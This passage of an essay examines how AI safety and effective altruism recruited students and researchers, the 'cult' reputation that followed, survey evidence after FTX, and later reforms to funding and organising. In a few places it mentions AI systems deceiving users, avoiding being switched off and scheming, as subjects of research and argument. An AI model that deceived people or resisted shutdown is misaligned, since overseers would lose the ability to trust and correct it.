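Critics also doubt that anyone can check the risk arguments. Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, had made the same complaint in a 2016 talk, where he called the fear of AI "Religion 2.0". According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he said AI risk was, like string theory, an interesting idea "completely inaccessible to experiment". The objection was stronger in 2016, when there were no capable general-purpose models to study. Researchers now test whether models deceive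 their users or try to avoid being switched off, but they cannot test extinction, so that part of the case will always depend on extrapolation.

Andreessen also argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come to life any more than a toaster will. But instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal-seeking system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, does not require the system to be alive. Experiments are needed to determine whether real systems behave this way.

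In an argument with Metz about forecasting AI progress, Davis cited METR's finding that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes slow down or stop, and that METR had also found AI slowing programmers down. Even a steady trend would not prove that AI will kill anyone, but most people would not call a forecast faith if new measurements could contradict it. Davis also pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are making an uncertain forecast too.

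The religious explanation also does not easily account for the scientists who changed their minds. Davis reminded Metz that Geoffrey Hinton's own impression was that the existential threat was above 50%, and that Hinton had clearly not got this from Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that many of Hinton's former students disagreed with him. Both were right, and eminent people on one side cannot settle the question while others, such as Yann LeCun, put the risk near zero. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the technology and had nothing to gain from joining a student society, so it is hard to argue that the fear spreads only among lonely young people looking for a cause.

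### Social pressure inside the community

The comparison is most useful as a warning about how much people can lose by changing their minds. A student who stops believing in AI risk halfway through a reading course loses some free dinners. Someone in Berkeley whose employer, housemates and partner all work on AI safety, and whose salary comes from a donor with the same beliefs, could lose their job, home and relationship at once. Even if nobody threatens them, they can see this risk and may find it easier not to look too closely at the arguments.

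Academics face some of the same pressure from their advisers. But a university department contains people who think its most fashionable ideas are wrong, and reviewers elsewhere have no reason to protect those ideas. AI safety had fewer such critics because so much of its discussion took place among friends. Transformer cites a 2025 paper that compared research on "scheming", or secret plotting by AI models, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The paper took the risk seriously but warned that a small, close group of researchers who already expected dangerous behaviour would be too quick to find it.

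Some insiders have said similar things. Jessica Taylor, a former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 that people had an incentive to invent reasons for expecting AGI soon, because the belief that it was near made their projects look important. She told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts may still let others think for them, "but not to the typical authorities". Brennan sees the same deference among effective altruists, where it usually leads to nothing worse than poorly considered opinions about charities.

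Brennan mostly advises people to keep connections outside the community. They should have several groups of friends, keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and be wary of any long argument that nothing else matters. Brennan also wants the community to be honest about job prospects. Programmes such as MATS turn away most applicants, so many people persuaded to devote their careers to AI safety will have to do other work, at least for a while, and they will find that easier if nobody has taught them that such work is pointless.

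## How bad impressions spread and how long they lasted

A person can decide from a friend's account that AI safety is a cult, without meeting a recruiter. Recruiters seldom hear about the second-hand impressions they cause, and nobody seems to have counted them among machine learning researchers. The evidence comes from personal accounts, interviews with researchers, and surveys mostly about EA rather than AI safety.

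### How one bad contact outlasts itself

Suppose a doctoral student raises an objection at an introductory talk and gets no answer. Afterwards, she tells her colleagues that the group is "a bit culty". She soon forgets most of the talk, but her colleagues remember the label. When one of them is invited to a reading group with free dinner, he sees the dinner as bait and stays away, so he never finds out whether her description was fair.

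A bad impression of a group can last for years without any further bad experience, because people who dislike the sound of the group have no reason to go to a meeting and test that impression. People who like the sound of it do go, and can change their minds if it disappoints them.

The label does more damage as the people who believe it become senior. An adviser can steer a student away from a topic, a reviewer can read a paper less generously, and a professor can pass over a job applicant. Hobbhahn thought recruiters should explain AI safety well even to academics who would never work on it, because those academics influence the next generation, review papers and help decide who gets funding. He came to suspect it mattered a great deal whether they found the field reasonable or dismissed it as science fiction driven by billionaires.

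He also expected an academic who had once taken him seriously to be less likely to dismiss the next person who raised the subject. This is plausible, but he did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next to check. His own reputation is a small example of a good impression spreading. He became known in parts of Europe as "the AI safety guy", and some people contacted him out of curiosity.

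### An example with 1,000 students

Second-hand bad impressions might outnumber first-hand ones. In a made-up example, suppose organisers approach 1,000 students and 5% leave hostile. If each of those 50 students tells six other people, 300 people have a bad impression of a group they may never have met. The total changes greatly if any one of these assumptions changes.

| Change to the example | People with a bad second-hand impression |
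|---|---|
| No change | 300 |
| Only 1% leave hostile | 60 |
| Each hostile student tells two people | 100 |
| Half the listeners disagree or don't care | 150 |
| All the listeners belong to one department of 400 | about 210 |
| Each listener tells half another person, on average, and so on | 600 |

The total depends most on how often listeners repeat the story. If each tells half a new person on average, the original 300 tell 150, who tell 75, and so on until the total reaches 600. If each tells 0.9 new people, the total is 3,000. At one or more, the story keeps spreading until there is no one new to tell. Most gossip about student societies probably dies out quickly, but "it's a cult" is easier to repeat than a complaint about an unanswered objection.

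Overlap between friends reduces the total much only in a small community. If the 50 students choose their listeners at random on a campus of 10,000, they reach about 296 different people. In a department of 400 they reach only about 210, and about 70 of those hear the story from at least two people. A listener may take a second warning as independent confirmation, even if both speakers went to the same talk, and become more confident of the bad impression.

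People pass on good impressions too. *The relative incidence of positive and negative word of mouth* (East, Hammond and Wright, 2007) covers 15 studies of what consumers tell each other about products. Positive comments were more common than negative ones in all 15, by an average of three to one. Older marketing research had found that dissatisfied customers talked at least twice as often as satisfied ones, but both findings can be true if satisfied customers greatly outnumber dissatisfied ones. In the example, if 300 students left pleased and told three people each, they would produce 900 good reports against 300 bad ones, even though each hostile student talks twice as much.

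Praise for a student group may be less persuasive than praise for a product. Most of the positive comments in the consumer studies were about the speaker's main brand, so a student group's praise might likewise come mainly from its committed members, which won't reassure a listener who already suspects the group is a cult. Praise and warnings may also reach different people. If computer scientists hear mostly praise and mathematicians hear mostly warnings, a favourable campus-wide average will hide a serious problem in the mathematics department.

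### What the mathematicians had heard

In the 2022 essay about university EA groups, Theo Hawking described a friend who worked on statistical inference, had an offer from a trading firm and hoped to give some of his income to charity. The friend did not want to follow EA's recommendations and freely called the movement a cult, though as far as Hawking knew, he had never been to an EA event. Hawking had heard much the same from other mathematicians at the university and called it their "folk wisdom".

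A rumour had also put Hawking off. When Hawking asked around about the local group, some people said confidently that EA wanted to trick students into signing away their future income in exchange for joining. This was probably a distortion of the pledge to give a tenth of one's income to charity. A rumour based on a real practice is hard to deny because the group has to admit the part that is true before explaining the rest.

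Hawking's bad impression faded through friendships with older members of the movement. Direct contact can undo a second-hand impression, but Hawking was already interested in rationality and so had a reason to spend time with those people. A mathematician who was content to think of EA as a cult might never meet any of them.

This is one writer's account of one university, and it suggests that a label can circulate among people who have never attended an event. It does not show that clumsy recruiting caused the rumours, because the mathematicians could have picked up the word "cult" from a website or from someone who disliked the movement's ideas.

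### Why organisers rarely hear about it

Hawking pointed out that an organiser who asks people why they left may not learn much. They owe the organiser nothing, and it is easiest to give an answer that ends the conversation. Saying "I'm too busy" is less awkward than telling an organiser that their friends seem like zealots. Students who stay away because of a rumour are even harder to reach, since their names never appear on an attendance list.

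Organisers can't tell which students left with a hostile impression, because most leave for ordinary reasons. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 students in the example never come back: 750 have other interests or too much coursework, and 50 are now warning their friends. The organisers see only that 800 people left. Feedback forms at the end of a course don't help, since only the people who stayed fill them in.

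In May 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked some university organisers how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023). The organisers may have been right not to worry much, but they were poorly placed to judge what others on campus thought of their group.

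### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

The best evidence about how long a conversation affects machine learning researchers comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented two arguments and asked whether each seemed valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems would have reasons to prevent people from switching them off.

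Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors invited replied, so finding 92 participants would have taken more than 1,800 invitations. The email offered payment for an interview about the future of AI and did not mention AI safety, so people who disliked AI safety had no special reason to refuse. But Gates thought the people who replied were more likely to be friendly, sociable people who had time to talk, wanted to help or wanted the money.

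Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. These are high figures for a single conversation with a stranger. None of the 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research, so a researcher's first reaction was a poor guide to what they did afterwards.

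The follow-up question measured whether researchers' beliefs had changed, but not in which direction, and it did not measure resentment. A researcher who became more convinced that the risk was nonsense could truthfully have answered yes. About 60% of those who had not accepted the argument about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. Many of the unconvinced may just have found the discussion interesting.

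Nearly everyone answered the follow-up email, and 72 of the 82 agreed to let Gates publish an anonymous transcript, which weakly suggests goodwill. But some researchers had seemed frustrated during the interviews, and Gates avoided asking them whether they had changed their minds. The paid academic interviews were also much gentler than a recruiting pitch. They show that one good conversation can still matter to people half a year later, which makes it more plausible that a bad one can too.

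Gates also checked whether researchers who already knew about AI safety were harder to persuade. If bad second-hand impressions had been common, they should have been less sympathetic than researchers who had not heard of the field. Gates found the opposite in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, although the relationship was weak. As with Field's survey, researchers may have been worried about AI before they learned about the field, so this does not prove that the field's reputation helped. But it counts against the idea that most researchers who had heard of AI safety had heard something that turned them against it.

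The evidence on junior researchers is similar. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in a survey from the summer of 2022, researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks from advanced AI than their seniors did. These junior researchers were closer in age and position to the students whom campus groups were recruiting. But both sets of data come from before the autumn of 2022, when the Stanford, Harvard and MIT groups were recruiting hard, so they provide little evidence about the effects of that campaign.

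### What surveys found before and after FTX

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, has repeatedly asked Americans whether they have heard of the movement. Many people say yes because they recognise the words. In its 2025 survey, 12% claimed to know of EA, but 8% claimed to know of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. The researchers therefore asked people to explain what EA is and judged the answers by a lenient and a strict standard.

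| Date of survey | People surveyed | Had heard of EA (lenient) | Had heard of EA (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300 | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 1–2% | about 1% |

The first survey, *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* (2022), took place before FTX collapsed. The drop since then probably does not mean people forgot about the movement, because later surveys had extra checks to catch people who looked up the answer, and *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) describes its results as roughly in line with polling from May 2022.

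Awareness was only a little higher among students. In April 2022, 7% met the lenient standard, as did 7.9% of those at the 50 top-ranked universities. Most students therefore had no detailed opinion of EA that FTX or anyone else could damage. But the test could miss the people Hawking described, because a mathematician who knew only that EA was "a cult" might not have been able to explain the term well enough to count.

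Between November 2022 and February 2023, as news of the FTX fraud was spreading, another survey found 233 students who had encountered EA. Only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. One reader of the FTX summary objected that interviewers had asked what EA meant and where students had heard of it, rather than whether they had any concerns. A student who thought less of EA because of FTX could easily have answered those questions without mentioning it.

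People who had heard of EA mostly liked it, even after FTX. In *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who met the strict standard felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. Including those who met only the lenient standard, the figures were 70% and 22%. By early 2025, 65–70% were positive and 20–28% negative, depending on the standard. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change from 2024, despite the apparent recovery. The 2024 sample was small, with only 39 people meeting the strict standard and another 34 meeting only the lenient one.

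FTX seems to have hurt EA's reputation with people who knew about both. In 2025, people who met the strict standard and had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not heard of FTX. In the 2024 survey, nine people brought up FTX when explaining what EA was. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the respondents with a negative view of it. This effect may be fading, since the share of Americans who had heard of FTX fell by three percentage points, to 16%, between the two surveys.

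In 2025, people who had never heard of EA read a short description of it, and 57% liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. Dislike was about three to four times as common among people who already knew of EA. Something they had heard or experienced may have put them off, but they were also younger, richer and better educated on average, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

The damage was clearest inside the movement. Researchers compared 951 members' satisfaction with EA before and after the collapse and found that 43% were less satisfied afterwards and 4% were more satisfied. Over 30% said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. Members had followed the scandal closely, and some had lost grants, so it is not surprising that they reacted more than people who had barely heard of the movement.

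None of these surveys looked separately at machine learning researchers. One reader of the FTX summary asked about that group, suspecting that people who knew EA but did not belong to it might think much worse of it than either its members or the public did. The reply was that nobody seemed to be planning such a survey. A national average cannot show whether researchers think worse of EA, because a few hundred hostile researchers would hardly change it, though they could matter a great deal to AI safety.

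### Growth despite bad recruiting

The strongest evidence against lasting harm is that AI safety grew anyway. MATS now turns away most of its applicants, and universities have no trouble finding students who want to work on safety. Professors at MIT and Stanford have joined the board of an alignment journal, and Yoshua Bengio runs a safety nonprofit. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay reported a significant increase in submissions to a recent conference about AI safety and existential risk.

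Hobbhahn also found that conversations grew easier during his years in Tübingen, although he had also become more senior and better at explaining the problem. About a year after publishing the essay, he added that he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and civil society groups, who were much more receptive than people had been before. He guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did, but that was still more than he had expected.

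The field grew despite bad recruiting, but that growth doesn't show that nobody was driven away. Suppose yearly applications to a programme rise from 100 to 600, but bad recruiting has driven away a fifth of the people who would otherwise have applied. Without it, the programme would have had 750 applications. Its staff would see a sixfold increase and have no record of the missing 150 people.

If there was a real loss, the most likely reason it went unnoticed is that AI systems improved. Hobbhahn thought academics' willingness to take safety seriously depended strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon or saw another wave of hype. Gates found that believing AGI would happen was close to a requirement for worrying about it. In early 2022, 22% of the researchers Gates interviewed thought it never would, and many of the others expected it to take more than fifty years.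 ChatGPT was released to the public a few months later and did more to change those views than politer campus groups could have.

FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing attitudes before and after November 2022. The warnings from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton followed in 2023. Researchers could have compared departments where recruiters had been pushy with similar departments where they had not, but nobody seems to have done so. It is reasonable to think that AI progress outweighed any damage to the field as a whole, though nobody can say how large the damage was.

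Nearly all the undergraduates who received Stanford's email in September 2022 have since graduated. Current undergraduates are more likely to have heard about AI risk from the news than from a former student who had a bad experience at a reading group. Professors stay much longer, so they could still use a label after students have stopped.

### Who still distrusted AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers remained sceptical in early 2025, but few of those who answered Field's survey had contempt for safety work. While 43% thought people overstated the catastrophic risks and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The 18 people from industry were the least likely to agree. These answers look more like disagreement about the danger than resentment of the people who work on it. But the survey may have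 missed the researchers who were most tired of AI safety, since they could have ignored the emailed invitation.

Distrust of the EA name may be stronger among organisations that have to protect their own reputations. One person inside the movement accepted the surveys' finding that few outsiders knew about FTX, but was "almost certain" that EA had lost credibility with important partners. Friendly organisations had told this person's group that they did not want to be publicly associated with it because of the group's connection to EA. Some people also claimed that those working in policy had reacted especially badly to FTX, but their evidence was hearsay.

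Some complaints come from newcomers who did join. A reader commenting on a Transformer article wrote that people inside AI safety organisations who do not accept "the doom thinking" end up feeling "crazy or ostracized". Another described outsiders who took the courses, volunteered and finally got jobs, but found that the culture still treated them as intellectually inferior. Two anonymous comments cannot establish how often this happens, but everyone who reads the article can see them, which is one way a bad impression can spread now.

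More polite recruiting would not win over AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who object to the focus on extinction itself. Better AI systems may even strengthen their case by giving companies more ways to do harm now.

The effect on hiring and supervision may take longer to appear. Someone who heard from colleagues that AI safety was a cult after starting a doctorate in 2022 would only now be finishing the degree. If they become a professor, they may not choose doctoral students until the end of the decade. By then they may have forgotten the remark or met safety researchers whose work they respect. If not, they could pass the label on to students who were still at school when the recruiting happened.

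## Changes to recruiting after the criticism, and whether they worked

The organisations that trained and paid student recruiters began to change their methods in 2022, while the number of campus groups was still growing. Over the next four years they rewrote their advice, stopped paying most undergraduates and moved AI safety groups out of effective altruism (EA). They usually explained their reasons publicly, so readers can tell which changes were responses to complaints. None of them seems to have asked the people who had been put off whether recruiting had improved.

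### New advice for organisers

Many new EA groups got their training from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In July 2022, McCurdy's *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* set out what CEA told students at the start of its programme. CEA advised organisers to admit when they didn't know an answer, and to spend roughly a fifth or more of their group work time learning about the problems the group discussed. They should present EA as an opportunity rather than a "guilt trip". If a member drifted away and didn't respond to a few messages, they should probably accept it.

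A footnote lists Theo Hawking's essay among the posts that most influenced the advice, so criticism clearly changed what organisers were told. Much of the wording came from the Global Challenges Project, whose scripted talk Hawking had disliked.

In the same advice, McCurdy told organisers to concentrate on "highly engaged members" and to divide their time in proportion to the good each person might do. McCurdy reasoned that someone who plans a whole career around EA ideas may do many times more good than someone who redirects a few donations. This habit worried Hawking, who imagined an organiser spending a free hour on eager Bob while sceptical Alice drifted away. McCurdy did want organisers to look for people who reason deeply, like Alice, but they would have to notice her before she left.

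### The Columbia essay and CEA's reply

A year later, a former president of Columbia's EA group published *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. He had joined despite hearing that the group was a cult. At a retreat, almost everyone he met called AI safety the most important cause, and he had no time to check their arguments. He went home convinced, and other members rewarded him socially for believing it. They asked him for reasons only when he began to doubt it. After rereading critics of EA, including Hawking, he decided he had been "duped".

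He had treated other students in much the same way. At the end of an introductory course, he asked five participants which problem they considered most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, though neither of the last two had a background in AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and never followed up with the other three.

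Readers objected that two students out of five is poor evidence of groupthink, and that nobody needs a degree in climate science to worry about the climate. One suggested asking whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words. That would be a fairer test than their backgrounds, but it doesn't excuse the organiser for dropping the other three.

McCurdy, who by then led CEA's university team, replied that CEA shared many of the concerns. Its interviewers put counterarguments to people who wanted to run groups, and the most common reason for rejecting a group was that its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them. McCurdy apologised for the writer's experience at a CEA event but disagreed that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgement, arguing that they also give students time to think and a chance to meet people who have acted on the ideas. McCurdy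 wanted everyone who attended a retreat to have another community to return to.

Screening organisers addresses one of the worst failures Hawking described, in which discussion leaders thanked a critic and carried on. Screening may also have become stricter because there was less funding. CEA (2023) reported in September that it had raised its standard for organisers for this reason and was turning away some people it would have liked to support.

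Organisers seem to have liked CEA's mentoring. In 2024 the programme reached 189 organisers in 34 countries, and CEA reports an average score of 9.1 for how likely they were to recommend it. The score doesn't measure how students felt, since an organiser who liked the mentoring could still handle a sceptic badly.

### Less pay for undergraduates

The Columbia writer had received what he called "an outrageous amount of money" to run a club, and expected his campus newspaper to attack EA if it found out. He suggested paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. CEA had already started requiring organisers to request its stipends, and held back part of the money until they finished the semester's work. In late 2023 it suspended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups. CEA (2024) said it thought the money could do more good elsewhere.

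Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran the larger programme. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) announced that the funder would accept no new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December. By then the typical US rate had settled at $21 to $27 an hour. The change covered AI safety groups as well as EA groups. Graduate students could still apply, because paying them was less unusual and their time was probably worth more.

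The foundation based the decision on surveys of organisers it had funded. On average, they said that pay had increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours, and some said they could not have run a group without it. But they reported that other students often viewed the stipends mildly or moderately negatively, and some organisers avoided mentioning them. Rose cited George Rosenfeld's essay on free spending and thought students with unusual ideas to explain shouldn't have to defend their pay as well. The foundation kept paying for food and retreats because it thought their benefits better justified the cost.

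The foundation made this change in direct response to the complaints about money, although it expected to lose some useful work. Rose called it a difficult decision. The evidence about campus opinion came from organisers guessing what their classmates thought.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, objected that stopping a cost-effective grant to look frugal wastes money. He thought it would also look shady, because organisers would have to explain why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had made an exception. Another reader answered that it was no exception if the calculation included the harm done by the bad impression. A third pointed out that a student group's main job is to attract people, so pay that repels them makes the group less effective. These replies are persuasive. Habryka's warning would apply better to a funder that hid its spending, whereas Open Philanthropy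 published its reasons.

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that unpaid organising favours students with family money and can also help them get jobs in the field later. One reader proposed keeping small stipends for students on financial aid, and the Columbia writer had proposed something similar. CEA had found financial need hard to track, but universities assess it every year when they award aid, so a rough version of the proposal seems possible.

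In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the programme and passed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that it thought could give organisers more active support. Under the new terms in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group would receive $500 to start with and could request more by submitting a budget. Only selected graduate organisers could receive a stipend. A year later, *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) still mentioned stipends only for graduate students.

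### Counting committed members

CEA continued to count highly engaged members, though one commenter on a post by sofiiaf thought people used the term less than they had a few years before. In an earlier update, CEA had argued that humanity would have a better chance of surviving the century with many more of these members. According to *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026), their number in groups that received CEA's standard support rose from about 200 in 2024 to about 275 in 2025. At a few universities that received extra help, it rose from 36 to 84. Part of the increase came from supporting more groups.

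CEA now tracks other data alongside the count. It uses LinkedIn to check how many recent participants hold jobs it considers valuable, and it measures satisfaction at its events. Li and colleagues say that growth risks giving newcomers bad experiences, and that CEA doesn't lower its standards to meet a target.

These precautions would still fail to detect a case like Alice's. CEA counts people who attend an introductory event as "exploring EA", and at the universities with extra help their number rose from 205 to 638 in a year. If Alice came once, got no answer to her objection and told her friends to stay away, CEA would still count her toward that increase.

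### AI safety leaves effective altruism

One reply to the Columbia essay proposed a bigger change, which was to give AI safety its own movement. Its writer feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA", because local groups could count new AI safety researchers far more easily than people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions. McCurdy found many of the reply's points compelling. Others worried that separate groups would become more uniform, since people who disagreed about causes would no longer meet. One reader wondered whether AI safety needed to be a movement at all, since most global health work is done without one.

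CEA had started mentoring a few AI safety groups by then, and knew its name might be a problem for them. In February 2024 it hired Agustín Covarrubias to work on this, and in August he and Neav Topaz moved the work out of CEA to form Kairos. CEA said the move would help it concentrate on groups devoted to EA's general principles. Kairos's mentoring programme accepted 35 people from 31 groups in its first independent round. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours instead kept its name and made AI its main focus in 2025.

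This narrower focus can be seen as more honest, because a student who signs up for an AI safety group knows the subject before the first meeting. The Columbia writer caricatured EA's introductory course as starting with effective charities and animals, reaching the end of the world in week four and announcing in week six that AI would kill everyone. He admitted exaggerating, but a student who joined to learn about charities could reasonably feel misled if the organisers had been hoping for an AI safety researcher all along.

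Keeping EA out of AI safety recruiting can also be seen as a way to avoid EA's damaged reputation. Gabriel Mukobi was already doing this at Stanford two months before FTX collapsed, so the fraud cannot have started the separation, though it gave organisers another reason to continue.

*Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, an essay first published on Substack, says that nobody working on AI safety has to advertise a connection to EA, and that a label can make alliances needlessly difficult. But it says some people had gone further and begun to disparage the movement. It calls this a mistake even as a tactic, because clever listeners would trace the ideas back to EA anyway.

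The essay also questions whether the new name is more honest. It argues that if organisers really wanted people to do the most good, they should have counted a student who compared the causes and chose animal welfare as a success. Organisers who drop the comparison are assuming that AI is the right answer. The writer illustrates the change with a renamed EA group's retreat, where hardly any of the roughly 25 people were vegetarian and a talk about giving to charity was poorly received. The essay describes this scene as fictionalised, so it illustrates the writer's worry but is weak evidence of a trend.

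A broader curriculum can also hide the group's purpose. In the essay, the writer complains that a summary of AI risks on a course by BlueDot, which runs online classes, covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before catastrophe. The writer had met several people who finished the course apparently unaware that anyone worried about extinction. Researchers in the 2022 reading study had asked for less emphasis on existential risk, but a recruiter could follow that advice so far that newcomers never learn why the group exists.

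Each explanation is probably true of some people, and both are probably true of many. The groups' money and staff are also far from fully separate. Kairos began inside CEA, gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, and now runs the Global Challenges Project's workshops. None of this is improper, and the groups have a good reason to teach one subject at a time. A particular group's honesty depends on whether it gives a straight answer to students who ask about its origins and funding.

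### Approaching researchers through academia

Some safety researchers tried to reach machine learning researchers through papers and events that counted toward an academic career, since student groups were poorly suited to reaching professors. In 2022 Richard Ngo and two colleagues restated the main argument for catastrophic risk in deep learning terms, and ICLR later published the paper. That December, Dan Hendrycks and others held a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, where doctoral students could submit work without reading LessWrong or joining any group.

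Research grants suit academics even better, because a professor can use them to pay students. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million with grants of up to £1 million. Applicants had to propose useful research but did not have to accept any view about the end of the world. Grants in any subject can attract people who care mainly about the money, but applicants at least have to show reviewers a plan.

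Arkose, a nonprofit founded by Vael Gates, came closest to offering the kind of conversation Marius Hobbhahn had recommended. Its staff contacted professors, doctoral students and engineers and offered them individual calls about safety research that suited their skills. Arkose reported that most people it advised said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. They were judging a service they had just chosen to use, so this is only modest evidence that it worked. Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money.

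Its closure does not mean that the approach failed, but funders were evidently more willing to pay for programmes for people early in their careers. Kairos announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

Academia also remains a poor fit for people who expect AI to transform the world soon. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that frontier research moves as far in that time as other fields do in years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said someone who expects AGI within two years might see writing papers as standing around. David Krueger said many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models, although access varies even among employees.

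### Criticism, lost money and new interest

The organisations' stated reasons suggest that criticism caused only some of the changes.

| Date | Change | Complaint it could answer | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CEA ended its paid organiser programmes at leading universities | Paid student recruiters | To focus on fewer kinds of group |
| July 2022 | CEA published advice against evangelising | Pushy recruiting | Earlier criticism and experience with groups |
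| September 2023 | CEA reported a higher standard for organisers | Organisers who could not answer objections | Less funding |
| Late 2023 | CEA suspended guaranteed stipends | Paid student recruiters | Better uses for the money |
| August 2024 | AI safety support left CEA | EA groups that steered students towards AI | Demand from AI safety groups, and CEA's focus on EA |
| December 2024 | Open Philanthropy announced the end of undergraduate stipends | Paid student recruiters | Organisers' reports of campus opinion |
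| July 2025 | Open Philanthropy handed AI safety groups to Kairos | None in particular | More active support for organisers |

In 2022, CEA began sending organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy because those at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had valued its help less than other organisations' (an average of 4.2 out of 7 against 5.1), not because of criticism. The stipends continued under another name. CEA also dropped its winter retreat for organisers in December 2024, solely to free staff for mentoring.

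The table could understate the critics' influence, since an organisation might rather cite its priorities than admit that its critics were right. Still, CEA's explanation of its higher standard is believable, because it said openly that it would have preferred to support more people. A shortage of money may have done as much as Hawking's essay to keep unprepared students from running groups.

Public interest in AI then made persuasion less necessary. SPAR, a research training programme run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Many applicants said recent events, including the break-in at Hugging Face, had drawn them in. A programme with that many applicants can spend its time on selection, so it would probably attract fewer complaints about pushiness even if its staff had learned nothing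 from the criticism.

A funder could test whether the reforms worked by asking everyone who came to a group's first event, some months later, what they thought of it and what they had told their friends. Most people might reply if the questions were short, as nearly all of Gates's interviewees did, though those researchers had already agreed to talk. The funder could then compare groups that followed the new advice with groups that didn't.

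### What stayed the same

Intensive events are still central to recruiting. Kairos considers short workshops the best way it knows to turn people already familiar with the ideas into full-time workers, and it planned six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. These workshops may be better run than the retreat the Columbia writer attended, and participants know that the subject is AI. But participants still spend several days among people who mostly agree, shortly before making a large decision.

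Some of those decisions have become larger. Kairos reports that its most promising participants now start useful work within about five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, and mentions people who left well-paid jobs or dropped out of university. Kairos treats the speed as a reason to invest more in early-career people. If AI is as dangerous as Kairos believes, starting months earlier matters. But a student who leaves university after a workshop has had little time to hear the best objections, and finds it harder to reverse course than someone who changes their mind while still enrolled.

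Kairos has handled personal information more carefully than the organisers Hawking criticised. In 2026 it began testing a shared database of programme participants and job applicants to help organisations find promising people. It calls the database "consent-first". Candidates can see everything in their profiles, add to it and leave whenever they like. Kairos says it built the database mainly to improve recruitment, but the rules also address the earlier complaint about notes kept without permission.

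Personal connections still matter in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to consider someone he already knew, because he had to vet everyone else. This is sensible for a small team in a hurry, but it means that an outsider who takes the courses and does good work may still lose a job to someone who has socialized with people in the field for years.

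## When moral urgency is a legitimate way to recruit scientists

A survey could show that a recruiting method works, but not that anyone should use it. Suppose a recruiter talks to 100 machine learning researchers. The argument alone persuades 20 of them to move into safety, and another 15 move only because they fear what their friends will think of them. If only the number of recruits matters, the social pressure helped. But those 15 changed careers for a reason unrelated to the danger of AI, and they would have a fair complaint against the recruiter even if they went on to do excellent work. An honest warning may also be right to give even if it persuades nobody.

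### Informing, urging and shaming

A recruiter can inform someone of a moral reason, urge them to act on it, or make them ashamed to refuse. A recruiter who tells a doctoral student "I think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone, and here is why" is informing her. The recruiter is urging her to act by saying "I think your next project should be about this," and shaming her by saying "I don't see how a decent person could keep doing your job."

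Informing a student about AI safety needs little defence, because she can check the argument and ignore it if it is bad. Urging her to join the field asks for part of her life, which some people find presumptuous. The Canadian philosopher Elmer Thiessen defends proselytizing, or trying to convert someone to a belief and a way of life, in *The Ethics of Evangelism and Cult Recruitment* (2013). He argues that trying to talk people out of a mistake honours them, whereas indifference insults them. He also borrows John Stuart Mill's point that anyone who silences a preacher for possibly being wrong is claiming never to be wrong themselves. These are good arguments for trying to persuade people, but they give much less support to asking again after someone has said no.

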